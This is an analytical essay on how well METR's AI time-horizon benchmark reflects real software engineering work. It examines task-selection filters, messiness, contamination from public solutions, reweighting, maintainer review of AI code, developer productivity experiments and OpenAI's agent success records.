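METR's tasks would differ from engineers' usual work even if the people attempting them were a random sample of the world's engineers. METR includes a task only if a program can score it, the instructions contain everything a person needs, a newcomer can do it, and METR can afford to pay several people to try it. Comparing people with AI systems would be hard without these requirements, but they also exclude much of engineers' daily work.

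### Four filters

#### Automatic scoring

The task of writing custom graphics-processor code for a trading program is easy to score automatically. The goal is to make the program 30 times as fast without losing any functions, so a script can time the new version and check its output. An ordinary job on the same program might be to reorganise the code so that the next engineer can change it safely. A script can check that the program still works, but not whether that engineer will find the code easier to change. METR concedes, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements.

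Automatic scoring may also favour AI systems because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Anything a program can grade can therefore become a training exercise. Thomas Kwa argues in his note for METR that to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, you essentially have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, "which is hard".

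Automatic scoring could also affect the growth rate. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, automatic scoring selects the work at which AI systems are improving fastest.

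#### Complete instructions

The data-conversion task comes with example files, and a baseliner can work out the conversion rules from them without asking anyone. By contrast, an engineer who gets a message saying that the sales team's export is broken has to find out what the team exports, what they expected to see, and perhaps that they need a different report. She would have done most of the job before she could write METR-style instructions for it.

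Kwa says that METR has no tasks in which an AI system goes back and forth with a person, which makes a three-year horizon ambiguous. It could mean that the system can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do it alone.

When the instructions are complete, AI agents sometimes do better than their horizons suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forum post by a member of METR's staff, gives the examples of writing a web browser, writing a C compiler and porting a huge game, each of which would take one person many weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect, but better than one would expect from a naive reading of their measured horizons. A published standard defines correct behaviour for a C compiler, and most jobs in a company's backlog have nothing comparable. METR's horizon could therefore understate what agents can do on work like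 this and overstate what they can do on the sales team's export.

#### No prior context

A baseliner needs to understand molecular simulation software to repair the input files, but she doesn't need to know anything about the people who wrote them.

A bug at work can look like a benchmark task, but fixing it can depend on knowing the history of the code. For example, an invoice might be a penny out because of a rounding rule that the company agreed with one customer six years ago. An engineer who remembers the agreement could deal with it in ten minutes, while somebody new might spend all day reading the code and then remove the rule by mistake.

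METR's contractors were much slower than the maintainers on METR's own code, but they could at least attempt the same issues. If only a colleague knows a crucial fact, a contractor working alone may never finish. An AI system without access to that colleague would have the same problem. The suite can't measure how often this happens.

#### Affordable human timing

Lee describes one of the longest tasks in the old suite, which takes people about 30 hours. The task is to fix the software that steers a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curves quickly even when its wheels slip. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

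An engineer might spend three months moving a company's customer records to a new database while the old one stays in use. METR could hardly pay people to do that repeatedly. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it. METR also wants several successful attempts per task. If half the attempts failed, and the failures took as long as the successes, three successful attempts would cost $48,000.

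Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that looking only at tasks that take a day or two biases the assessment in AI's favour, because a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects that last months or years.

Very few of METR's shorter tasks can be ruined by a single mistake, which METR says is partly to save money on human attempts. If a person paid to attempt a task ruined it in the seventh hour, METR would owe seven hours' pay without getting a usable completion time. But engineers do plenty of work in which one wrong command can delete customers' data.

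Long projects tend to fail several of these filters at once. The database move depends on other teams, its goals may change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Lee expects such complexities to matter more as AI systems take on tasks that last weeks or months. METR's tasks therefore probably differ most from real work at the longest durations, where the newest AI systems' time horizons fall.

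### METR's study of messiness

Kwa and colleagues tested how much some of these differences matter within the suite. They describe five ways in which their tasks differ systematically from real ones:

- A program scores the result.
- The AI system doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
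- The environment rarely changes unless the AI system changes it.

Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the use of a resource or has a changing environment. They used the factors to score every task that takes people a minute or longer. This excluded the very short SWAA tasks and left those from HCAST and RE-Bench. They then divided the scored tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, with about 50 tasks in each.

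AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. No system succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, according to Nathan Witkin's article in Transformer. The best systems completed about half of the whole suite, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the effect of messiness, because the whole suite includes the SWAA tasks, which take people a few seconds.

Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 63 failed attempts. GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its 31 failures, but o1, a model released about a year later, did so in only two of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. Its failures were also on harder tasks, since it could do more of the easy ones. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback on their work or had to look for information, and the engineer with the broken export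 faces both problems.

AI models succeeded less often on the messier half of the tasks, but their success rate rose at a similar pace in both halves. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on messier tasks was levelling off.

#### Should the messier half be the headline?

Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making performance on the messier half of the tasks METR's main result. METR says the 16 messiness factors capture differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones, so the tasks with more of them should be closer to an engineer's work. Witkin adds that the benchmark wouldn't have had the same impact if METR had publicised the chart for the messier half instead.

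Witkin is right that the overall figure overstates how well AI systems would perform for an employer whose work is messy. His point concerns the level of performance rather than the trend, which METR cares about most and which was similar in both halves.

His 30% success rate can't simply replace the time horizon, because it depends on how long the tasks in the messier half are as well as how messy they are. To get a comparable time horizon, METR would have to fit a success curve to the messier half alone. With about 50 tasks, the result would be very uncertain, and Kwa says in his note for METR that the data are insufficient for some analyses of subsets.

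The small number of tasks also weakens the reply to Witkin. Each half has only about 50 tasks, so progress on messy tasks could be moderately slower without anyone noticing. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out meaningfully slower trends on the tasks AI would need to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

Both the messier and the less messy half of the benchmark contain only tasks that passed the filters. A program scored even the messiest of them, and a person with no knowledge of the project could attempt it. Researchers who compared the two halves might well find that messiness affects AI success, but they would learn little about its effect in engineers' work, where tasks can be much messier.

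### Tasks with public solutions

Memorised answers can make an AI system's horizon too long even when the tasks match engineers' work perfectly. Witkin reports in Transformer that 64 of HCAST's tasks, about 34%, have public solutions. He thinks leading models were almost certainly trained on those solutions.

METR's original suite used only 97 of the HCAST tasks, and it is unclear how many of the 64 were among them. Witkin tried to find out by looking up the suite's task families in the HCAST paper, which rates each family's risk of contamination. He matched 35 of the 46 families. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Between 24% and 48% of the 46 families therefore had public solutions, depending on the 11 he couldn't match. The share of tasks could differ, because some families contain more tasks than others.

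It is much less clear how much this lengthened the horizons. A model may have seen a solution during training without being able to reproduce it. Witkin worries most that any inflation would be uneven, with models gaining on some tasks and not others, and that readers couldn't tell whether a model had remembered a solution or worked it out.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that memorised answers haven't inflated the horizons enormously. First, most horizons changed by no more than 10% when METR removed the public tasks from the suite. However, this probably didn't remove every task of concern, because a private task can have a public solution. Second, if memorisation had greatly inflated the horizons, forecasts based on contractors' times should have been far too high for the unseen issues in METR's own code. They weren't, but this evidence is weak because there were only four issues.

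AI companies can also gain an advantage without seeing any solutions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of one to four hours, which is where the horizons of the leading 2025 systems fell. The topic of each task is public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without thinking of METR. Each extra task solved would raise the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

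Engineers also do work that thousands of people have done before, such as setting up a common software package, and remembering a public solution helps with such work. But nobody has shown that it is as common in engineers' jobs as in METR's suite, which is a problem for external validity.

### The update of November 2026

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues relaxed two of the filters. They tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, using some tasks much longer than before and others more open-ended.

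*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* had predicted that METR's evaluators might struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure the best AI systems. METR addressed this by relying less on timing people. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

#### Results on tasks with checkable answers

Progress continued exponentially on tasks whose results can be checked. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

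Both figures depend on the estimated human times. In an invented example, the horizon appears to rise from ten hours to 40 in 7.2 months, a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the "40-hour" tasks would really take people only 20 hours, the doubling time is 7.2 months. If they would take people longer than 40 hours, AI systems are improving faster than METR reports.

#### Results on tasks that need judgement

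METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and had its staff score the designs. This is much closer to real work than converting data files, since METR's researchers design evaluations for a living and no script can distinguish good designs from bad ones.

Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But it also says that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than what METR would need in practice. Faisal interprets them as promising but not yet usable, which seems reasonable.

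In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results can't go on METR's main chart because "borderline above the bar" is a grade, not a measure of how many hours of human work the AI system can do. Going from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year is progress, but it has no doubling time, and nobody knows how many more such steps would make the designs useful. The suite also has few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify, and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

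Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. It would have been odd if they had done equally well, because so much of their training relies on answers a program can check.

The new tasks are suggestive but indirect evidence about software engineers. Designing an evaluation is AI research, whereas engineers more often have to judge which bug to fix first or whether a design will still make sense in two years. The results show that an AI system can be very good at long tasks with checkable answers and still produce nothing that experts would use when it has to decide what is worth doing. They don't show how much of their time engineers spend on such decisions.

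### Can reweighting repair the mix?

If a suite has the right kinds of tasks in the wrong proportions, a researcher can correct the proportions afterwards. Pollsters do the same when too many pensioners answer the phone. She gives each kind of task the weight

weight = share of real work ÷ share of the suite

In the earlier example, 75% of the suite's two-hour tasks were tidy, compared with 25% of the engineer's. If the suite has 100 such tasks, each of the 75 tidy ones gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and each of the 25 messy ones gets 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The AI system completes 45 tidy tasks and 5 messy ones, so its weighted successes are 45 × 1/3 + 5 × 3 = 30. The weights add up to 100, so the weighted success rate is 30 / 100 = 30%, the same as before.

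The correction makes the result less precise, because 25 messy tasks now determine three quarters of it. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted tasks that would carry about as much information:

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Here that is 100² / (75 × 1/9 + 25 × 9) = 10,000 / 233.3, or about 43. The random error is therefore about 1.5 times as large as it would be with 100 tasks in the right proportions. The loss is larger when the suite is further from the engineer's work:

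| Tidy share of the engineer's tasks | Weight of a tidy task | Weight of a messy task | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 2 | 75 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 3 | 43 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 3.6 | 31 |

A serious attempt at prediction needs more than two kinds of task. OpenAI reports that its agents have success rates of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for serving systems. Suppose someone did only these three kinds of work. If 60% of her tasks were monitoring and the other two kinds were 20% each, the agents would complete 59% of her tasks. If 60% were writing code for serving systems instead, they would complete 38%. Combining all three kinds into one category would hide this difference.

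Finer categories leave fewer tasks in each. If one task out of 100 had to represent a fifth of an engineer's work, it would get a weight of 20, and the effective number of tasks would be about 22 even if everything else were in proportion. Whether the AI system succeeded or failed on that task would change the overall success rate by 20 percentage points.

Reweighting also assumes that the messy tasks in the suite are like the messy tasks at work. This is doubtful because METR's filters leave only tasks that can be scored automatically and don't depend on a colleague's memory. Tripling the weight of the suite's messy tasks may therefore not make the results more representative of engineers' work.

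The method cannot assign a weight to work that is missing from the suite, because it would have to divide by that work's share of the suite, which is zero. Ignoring the missing work amounts to assuming that the AI system does as well on it as on everything else.

A researcher who doesn't want to assume that can still work out the limits. Let *u* be the share of the engineer's two-hour tasks that have no counterpart in the suite, and let *s* be the AI system's reweighted success rate on the rest. If it fails at all of the missing work, its overall success rate is

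(1 − *u*) × *s*

and if it succeeds at all of it, the rate is

(1 − *u*) × *s* + *u*

If *s* is 30% and *u* is 40% (an invented figure), the overall success rate is between 18% and 58%. For a success curve with a slope *b* of 0.6, the 50% horizon is then between 21 minutes and almost three hours.

The gap between the two limits equals *u*, however many tasks the suite contains. METR could add another thousand data-conversion tasks without narrowing the gap. To narrow it, METR would have to test AI systems on some of the missing work, as it began to do in November by asking them to design evaluations.

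## Tests of the benchmark against real software work

Nobody has yet given AI systems a random sample of software engineers' tasks and compared the results with METR's success curves. The nearest substitutes are a review by project maintainers of AI-written code, two experiments with developers working on their own projects, and AI companies' records of how often agents succeed at employees' tasks.

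### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, counts an AI system's solution as a success if it passes automated tests. In the projects, a maintainer reads a change before merging it into the official code. In the study described in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers judged solutions to the benchmark's tasks. The study therefore tests generalisation across conditions, specifically scoring methods.

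METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI system had written the code. They either accepted each solution or requested changes and gave a reason.

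Nearly all the solutions the maintainers reviewed had passed the tests, and METR counted solutions that failed as rejected. To check this assumption, METR also showed the maintainers some failed solutions to 27 issues. The tests had failed a valid solution on only one of those issues.

#### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree on what good code is. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without telling them that these were human solutions or had been merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR then divided every AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

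This adjustment is correct if maintainers accept 68% of good solutions and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad ones, a 34% acceptance rate means only (34 − 10) / (68 − 10) = 41% of the solutions are good. The 68% is also an estimate from just 47 solutions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

After the adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than automatic test scores, compared with 35 points without it. A test score is therefore a poor guide to how much of an AI system's work a maintainer would merge.

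Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality, an improvement that the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

Acceptance rates also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. METR considers the overall difference only weak evidence that real usefulness is improving more slowly than test scores.

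#### Fifty minutes or eight

METR also fitted success curves to both sets of results, using the benchmark annotators' estimates of human time:

| AI model | 50% horizon by automatic tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
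| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon is about six times as long when measured by tests as when measured by maintainers' decisions. (METR says roughly seven times, presumably from unrounded figures.) METR doesn't mention adjusting these horizons for the 68%. If it didn't adjust them, part of the gap reflects how strict the maintainers were with everyone's code.

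The gap also depends on whose task times are used to measure it. The exponent *k* for converting baseliners' times to the annotators' estimates was about 2.5, so the reverse conversion uses 1/2.5 = 0.4. A 6.25-fold gap in the annotators' estimates would then be 6.25^0.4, or about a factor of two, in baseliners' time. This conversion rests on only six timed tasks, but it suggests that a sixfold correction to METR's main chart would be too large.

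GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon when success is measured by automatic tests, but ties for the shortest when it is measured by maintainers' decisions, mainly because its code quality was worse than that of the Anthropic models. No single conversion factor for all AI systems could produce this change in ranking. However, SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to get many of these horizons, and their exact order may be unreliable.

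#### No chance to revise

Each AI model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor would normally read the comments, make changes and submit the code again. The human solutions in the study had already been merged, so METR was comparing the models' first attempts with people's finished work.

METR says the study doesn't show that the models are incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. A model could probably rename a badly named variable after one comment, but a solution that misunderstands the issue might need several rounds of review, each taking up the maintainer's time.

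Needing one round of review comments wouldn't disqualify a human engineer, so it shouldn't automatically disqualify an AI system. A fairer study would give AI systems and newcomers to the project the same number of reviews and measure how much maintainer time each used. METR suggests a similar comparison of how long people and AI agents take to produce a finished solution.

Some conditions favoured the AI systems. Maintainers knew that the code had passed an automatic check, and they ignored missing tests, which a real project would often ask for. The human solutions also changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes. METR suspects that similar lessons apply to other benchmarks, but the study didn't include METR's own suite.

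### Do developers work faster with AI?

METR's 2025 field experiment changed the people, the tasks and the conditions at once. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects. They described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had made them faster. According to the blog post *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), they used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The result applies to those tools, which are now well out of date.

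This result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The maintainer review makes it slightly less surprising, since maintainers wouldn't have merged many of those solutions.

#### Why an AI system can succeed often and still slow people down

A time horizon describes what an AI system can do alone, whereas the experiment measured how long people took when they could use one. Suppose a developer gives a task to an AI system, checks the result, and does the task herself if the system fails. Let T be the time she would need alone, *p* the system's chance of success, and *r* the time she spends giving instructions and checking. Her expected time is

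*r* + (1 − *p*) × T

AI saves her time only if *r* is less than *p* × T.

Take a task that a contractor would need an hour for and a maintainer 12 minutes. The AI system has a 50% chance of success, and giving instructions and checking takes eight minutes. (These numbers are invented, though the ratio of five is at the low end of what METR found on its own code.)

| Person | Time alone | Expected time with AI | Change |
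|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 60 minutes | 8 + 30 = 38 minutes | 37% less |
| Maintainer | 12 minutes | 8 + 6 = 14 minutes | 17% more |

The same AI system, with a horizon of one hour in contractors' time, speeds up the contractor but slows down the maintainer. METR's horizons can therefore be correct even if AI slows down experienced developers.

Conversely, an AI system that never finishes a task alone could still save time by finding the right file or explaining an error message. An experiment like METR's can show whether AI is useful to a group of developers, but converting the result into a time horizon requires knowing how they used the AI.

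#### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. The data covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, done by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

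Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI would cut from 20 hours to 2.

Holding back tasks could bias the result. Suppose AI shortens four fifths of a developer's tasks by 10% and the remaining fifth by 60%. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 20%. But if the developer submits only the first kind, the measured saving is 10%.

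METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit people who valued AI highly. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR thinks the first two problems probably make its estimates of the time saved too low. It also thinks developers likely benefit more from AI in early 2026 than they did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Bowley criticises posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost and leave out METR's main finding that the experiment no longer works.

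An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), shows how much the speed-up could depend on the developers and tasks. It combines estimates for different groups into an average speed-up of 20%. But the paper deliberately uses values at the high end to explore the effect of selection, and says the figure isn't a best guess.

So the follow-up neither supports applying the 19% slowdown to current tools nor provides a reliable figure to replace it. If developers won't work without AI, that suggests they value it, but the first experiment showed that developers can be wrong about whether it saves them time.

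### Records of agents at work

OpenAI's internal data come closer to testing claim B because they describe work that people wanted done. They test all three generalisations at once, since they cover OpenAI's research staff doing their own tasks in their usual working conditions. If the success rate differs from METR's, it is hard to tell which change caused the difference.

According to OpenAI's November figures, which included the rise to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, agents' estimated success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

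#### Which tasks, and whose success?

The figures cover only tasks researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers keep the hardest work for themselves, the success rate will be higher than it would be for all their work. The rate could also fall as agents improve if researchers start giving them harder tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may account for some of the improvement.

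For its September report, OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI kept only tasks whose outcome it could determine, which may exclude much of the open-ended work that METR's suite also lacks. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including infrastructure engineers and managers, so many of the tasks may be ordinary software engineering.

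In OpenAI's September report, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had stepped in, as happened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In its November report, OpenAI counted only successes without human help and also changed its method in other ways, so joining the two series into one trend would be misleading.

Even "without human help" means something different on METR's suite. METR's instructions are complete, whereas a researcher might give an agent two lines and add the missing details when it asks. Under OpenAI's November definition, that agent hasn't succeeded on its own, even though a new colleague would have asked the same question.

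OpenAI's human times are also estimates. OpenAI has not said whether they are for the researcher who wrote the code or for someone who has never seen it, so a success rate for "two-hour tasks" is hard to compare with METR's.

#### Turning the success rates into horizons

The two November bands are enough for a rough success curve. Treat each band as a single task length at its geometric midpoint, which is about 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second. The second is exactly one doubling longer, so the slope *b* is the difference in log-odds between the two success rates:

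| Month | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Slope *b* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 0.69 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 0.46 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. Success rates rose in both bands, but the curve became flatter, and extending a flatter curve to 80% gives a much shorter task.

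The 80% figures are fragile because they fall about three doublings below the first band in October. Worse results on the longer tasks, with agents succeeding at 32% instead of 35%, would have raised October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 28. The 50% figures are more reliable because they are closer to the data.

The October figure of 133 minutes is close to METR's original figure for GPT-5, which came out 14 months earlier. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, a 14-month lag means about a 15-fold difference in horizon.

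### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam bases his criticism of METR-style charts on 80% horizons. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, and calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Multiplying these figures gives benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours. These are estimates from a rule of thumb, not METR measurements. The rule is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gaps would still be large, at 15 and 27 times, and Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October.

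#### Why 80% is a demanding threshold

Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an impossible or overly vague request from a researcher, or a broken tool. METR checks its tasks for these faults, but nobody checks a researcher's requests for them.

Suppose an AI system has a 50% horizon of two hours on sound tasks, with a slope of 0.6, and 15% of requests are bound to fail. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it has to complete 0.80 / 0.85 = 94% of the sound ones:

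| Requests bound to fail | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 15% | about 80 minutes | about 5 minutes |

The faulty requests shorten the 50% horizon by a third and the 80% horizon by a factor of five. If 20% or more of requests were bound to fail, the system could not reach 80% success even on the shortest tasks. Mistakes by the AI classifier would have a similar effect, because it would mark some successes on very easy tasks as failures.

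Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and says that other plausible adjustments don't change his conclusions much. The rough calculation above makes no such allowance, so it is partly a coincidence that it also gives 16 minutes for October. The size of the allowance matters because, as the table shows, a few percentage points of unavoidable failures can have a larger effect at 80% than months of progress.

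Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. OpenAI's published figures support slow growth at 80%, but the 50% horizon grew much faster over a similar period. His claim that the gap is growing therefore depends heavily on which success threshold is used.

#### Can known differences explain the gap?

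Naam acknowledges that METR expected people who know a field well to be faster than its baseliners, perhaps by a factor of ten, and says the gaps he finds are "not a mere ten-fold". But the effect of knowing the code multiplies with the effect of stricter scoring. Knowing the code made METR's maintainers five to 18 times faster than contractors, and the maintainer review suggests that stricter scoring shortens horizons by a factor of two to six. The combined factor is between ten and about 110, a range that includes Naam's gaps of 33 and 41.

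The gap is no larger than one would expect from differences METR had already found, so it is not evidence against claim A. This doesn't prove that context and scoring cause the gap, because both ranges come from small samples of other work, METR measured the second at a 50% success rate, and OpenAI's estimates of human time may already assume someone new to the code.

Naam's claim about the level is well supported. OpenAI's records show that a benchmark horizon of many hours is much longer than the tasks an AI system can take over from OpenAI's staff.

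A researcher who checks an agent's work every 20 minutes may get a lot done with it, even if the agent rarely finishes a long task alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. It also reports that METR examined Anthropic's progress and judged that AI assistance had probably caused most of a recent acceleration, though METR ran no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

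| Test | Engineers involved | Kind of work | What counted as success | Result relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer review | Four maintainers of three open-source projects | Small fixes from SWE-bench Verified | A maintainer would merge the first attempt | 24 points below test scores; horizon of 8 minutes instead of 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| METR's 2025 experiment | Experienced open-source developers | Tasks from their own projects | Less working time with AI | 19% more time, although models solved about half of SWE-bench Verified; no horizon |
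| METR's follow-up | 57 open-source developers | Tasks from their own projects | Less working time with AI | 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, both unreliable; no horizon |
| OpenAI's November records | OpenAI's research staff | Tasks they gave to agents | Success without human help, as estimated by OpenAI | 50% horizon of roughly 133 minutes, close to GPT-5's on METR's suite 14 months earlier |
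| Naam's reading of OpenAI's records | OpenAI's research staff | Tasks they gave to agents | 80% success, adjusted for faulty requests and tools | About 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than projected from benchmarks |
| Naam's reading of Google's records | Google staff | Tasks inside the company | 80% success | About 9 minutes, 41 times shorter than projected from benchmarks |

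## Whether the growth rate generalises when the level does not

OpenAI's agents reliably complete much shorter tasks at work than benchmark horizons suggest, but METR's chart could still accurately show how fast AI systems are improving. If the horizon for real work is always one fifth of the benchmark horizon, both double at the same rate. When the benchmark horizon goes from 100 minutes to 200, the horizon for real work goes from 20 to 40.

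This is why Kwa and colleagues care more about the growth rate than the level. They start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the trend at that point, a doubling time of 218 days, and calculate that AI systems would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true horizon were half as long, that would delay the date by only 0.6 years, but a true doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

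Even Naam, who thinks the chart is badly misleading, points out that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, AI systems would take about two years to close that gap, and about a year and a half to close the 33-fold gap he finds at OpenAI. A constant gap therefore delays the forecasts but otherwise changes them little.

### When the gap cancels

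The argument works only if the ratio between the two horizons stays the same over time. If it changes, then

doublings per year in real work = doublings per year on the benchmark − doublings per year of the gap

A benchmark horizon that doubles every 120 days doubles 3.04 times a year. Suppose the gap widens from fivefold to tenfold over that year. Real work then gets only 2.04 doublings, and its doubling time is 365 / 2.04, or about 179 days. The table shows other rates of change, all invented, for a gap that starts at fivefold:

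| Change in the gap each year | Doubling time in real work | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 90 days | 1.25-fold |
| Stays the same | 120 days | 5-fold |
| Widens 1.5-fold | 149 days | 11-fold |
| Widens twofold | 179 days | 20-fold |
| Widens fourfold | 350 days | 80-fold |

The ratio also has to be the same for short tasks and long ones. AI systems' horizons keep lengthening, so a gap that depends on task length will also change over time. (The exponent *k* in the earlier rescaling formula has this effect.) Suppose the gap is fivefold for one-hour tasks and tenfold for eight-hour tasks. In the 360 days the benchmark horizon takes to double three times, from one hour to eight, the horizon for real work doubles only twice, from 12 minutes to 48. Its doubling time is therefore 180 days rather than 120.

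A gap caused by lack of context might shrink instead. On METR's own code, contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers on all four issues that both groups attempted, whether the maintainers needed five minutes or 20. The extra time looks more like a fixed amount spent learning the code than a multiple of the maintainers' time.

If contractors always needed 80 minutes more than maintainers, a horizon of two hours in contractors' time would be 40 minutes in maintainers' time, and a horizon of four hours would be 160 minutes. One doubling on the benchmark would then be two doublings in maintainers' time, and the 80 minutes would make little difference for tasks lasting several days. But four small issues, one of which the contractor didn't finish properly, are weak evidence that the extra time is fixed. Bigger jobs probably require people to learn more, and Kwa and colleagues note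 that newly hired junior engineers often take weeks to become useful.

The gap in time horizon between two kinds of work can change even when AI systems improve equally fast at both. In METR's formula, the number of times the horizon doubles per year is the yearly rise in the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length, divided by the slope *b*. If the log-odds rise by 1.8 a year, the horizon doubles three times a year in work where *b* is 0.6 and 4.5 times a year in work where *b* is 0.4.

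### The trend on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues checked their trend on SWE-bench Verified, using published results for six AI systems and the annotators' estimates of human time:

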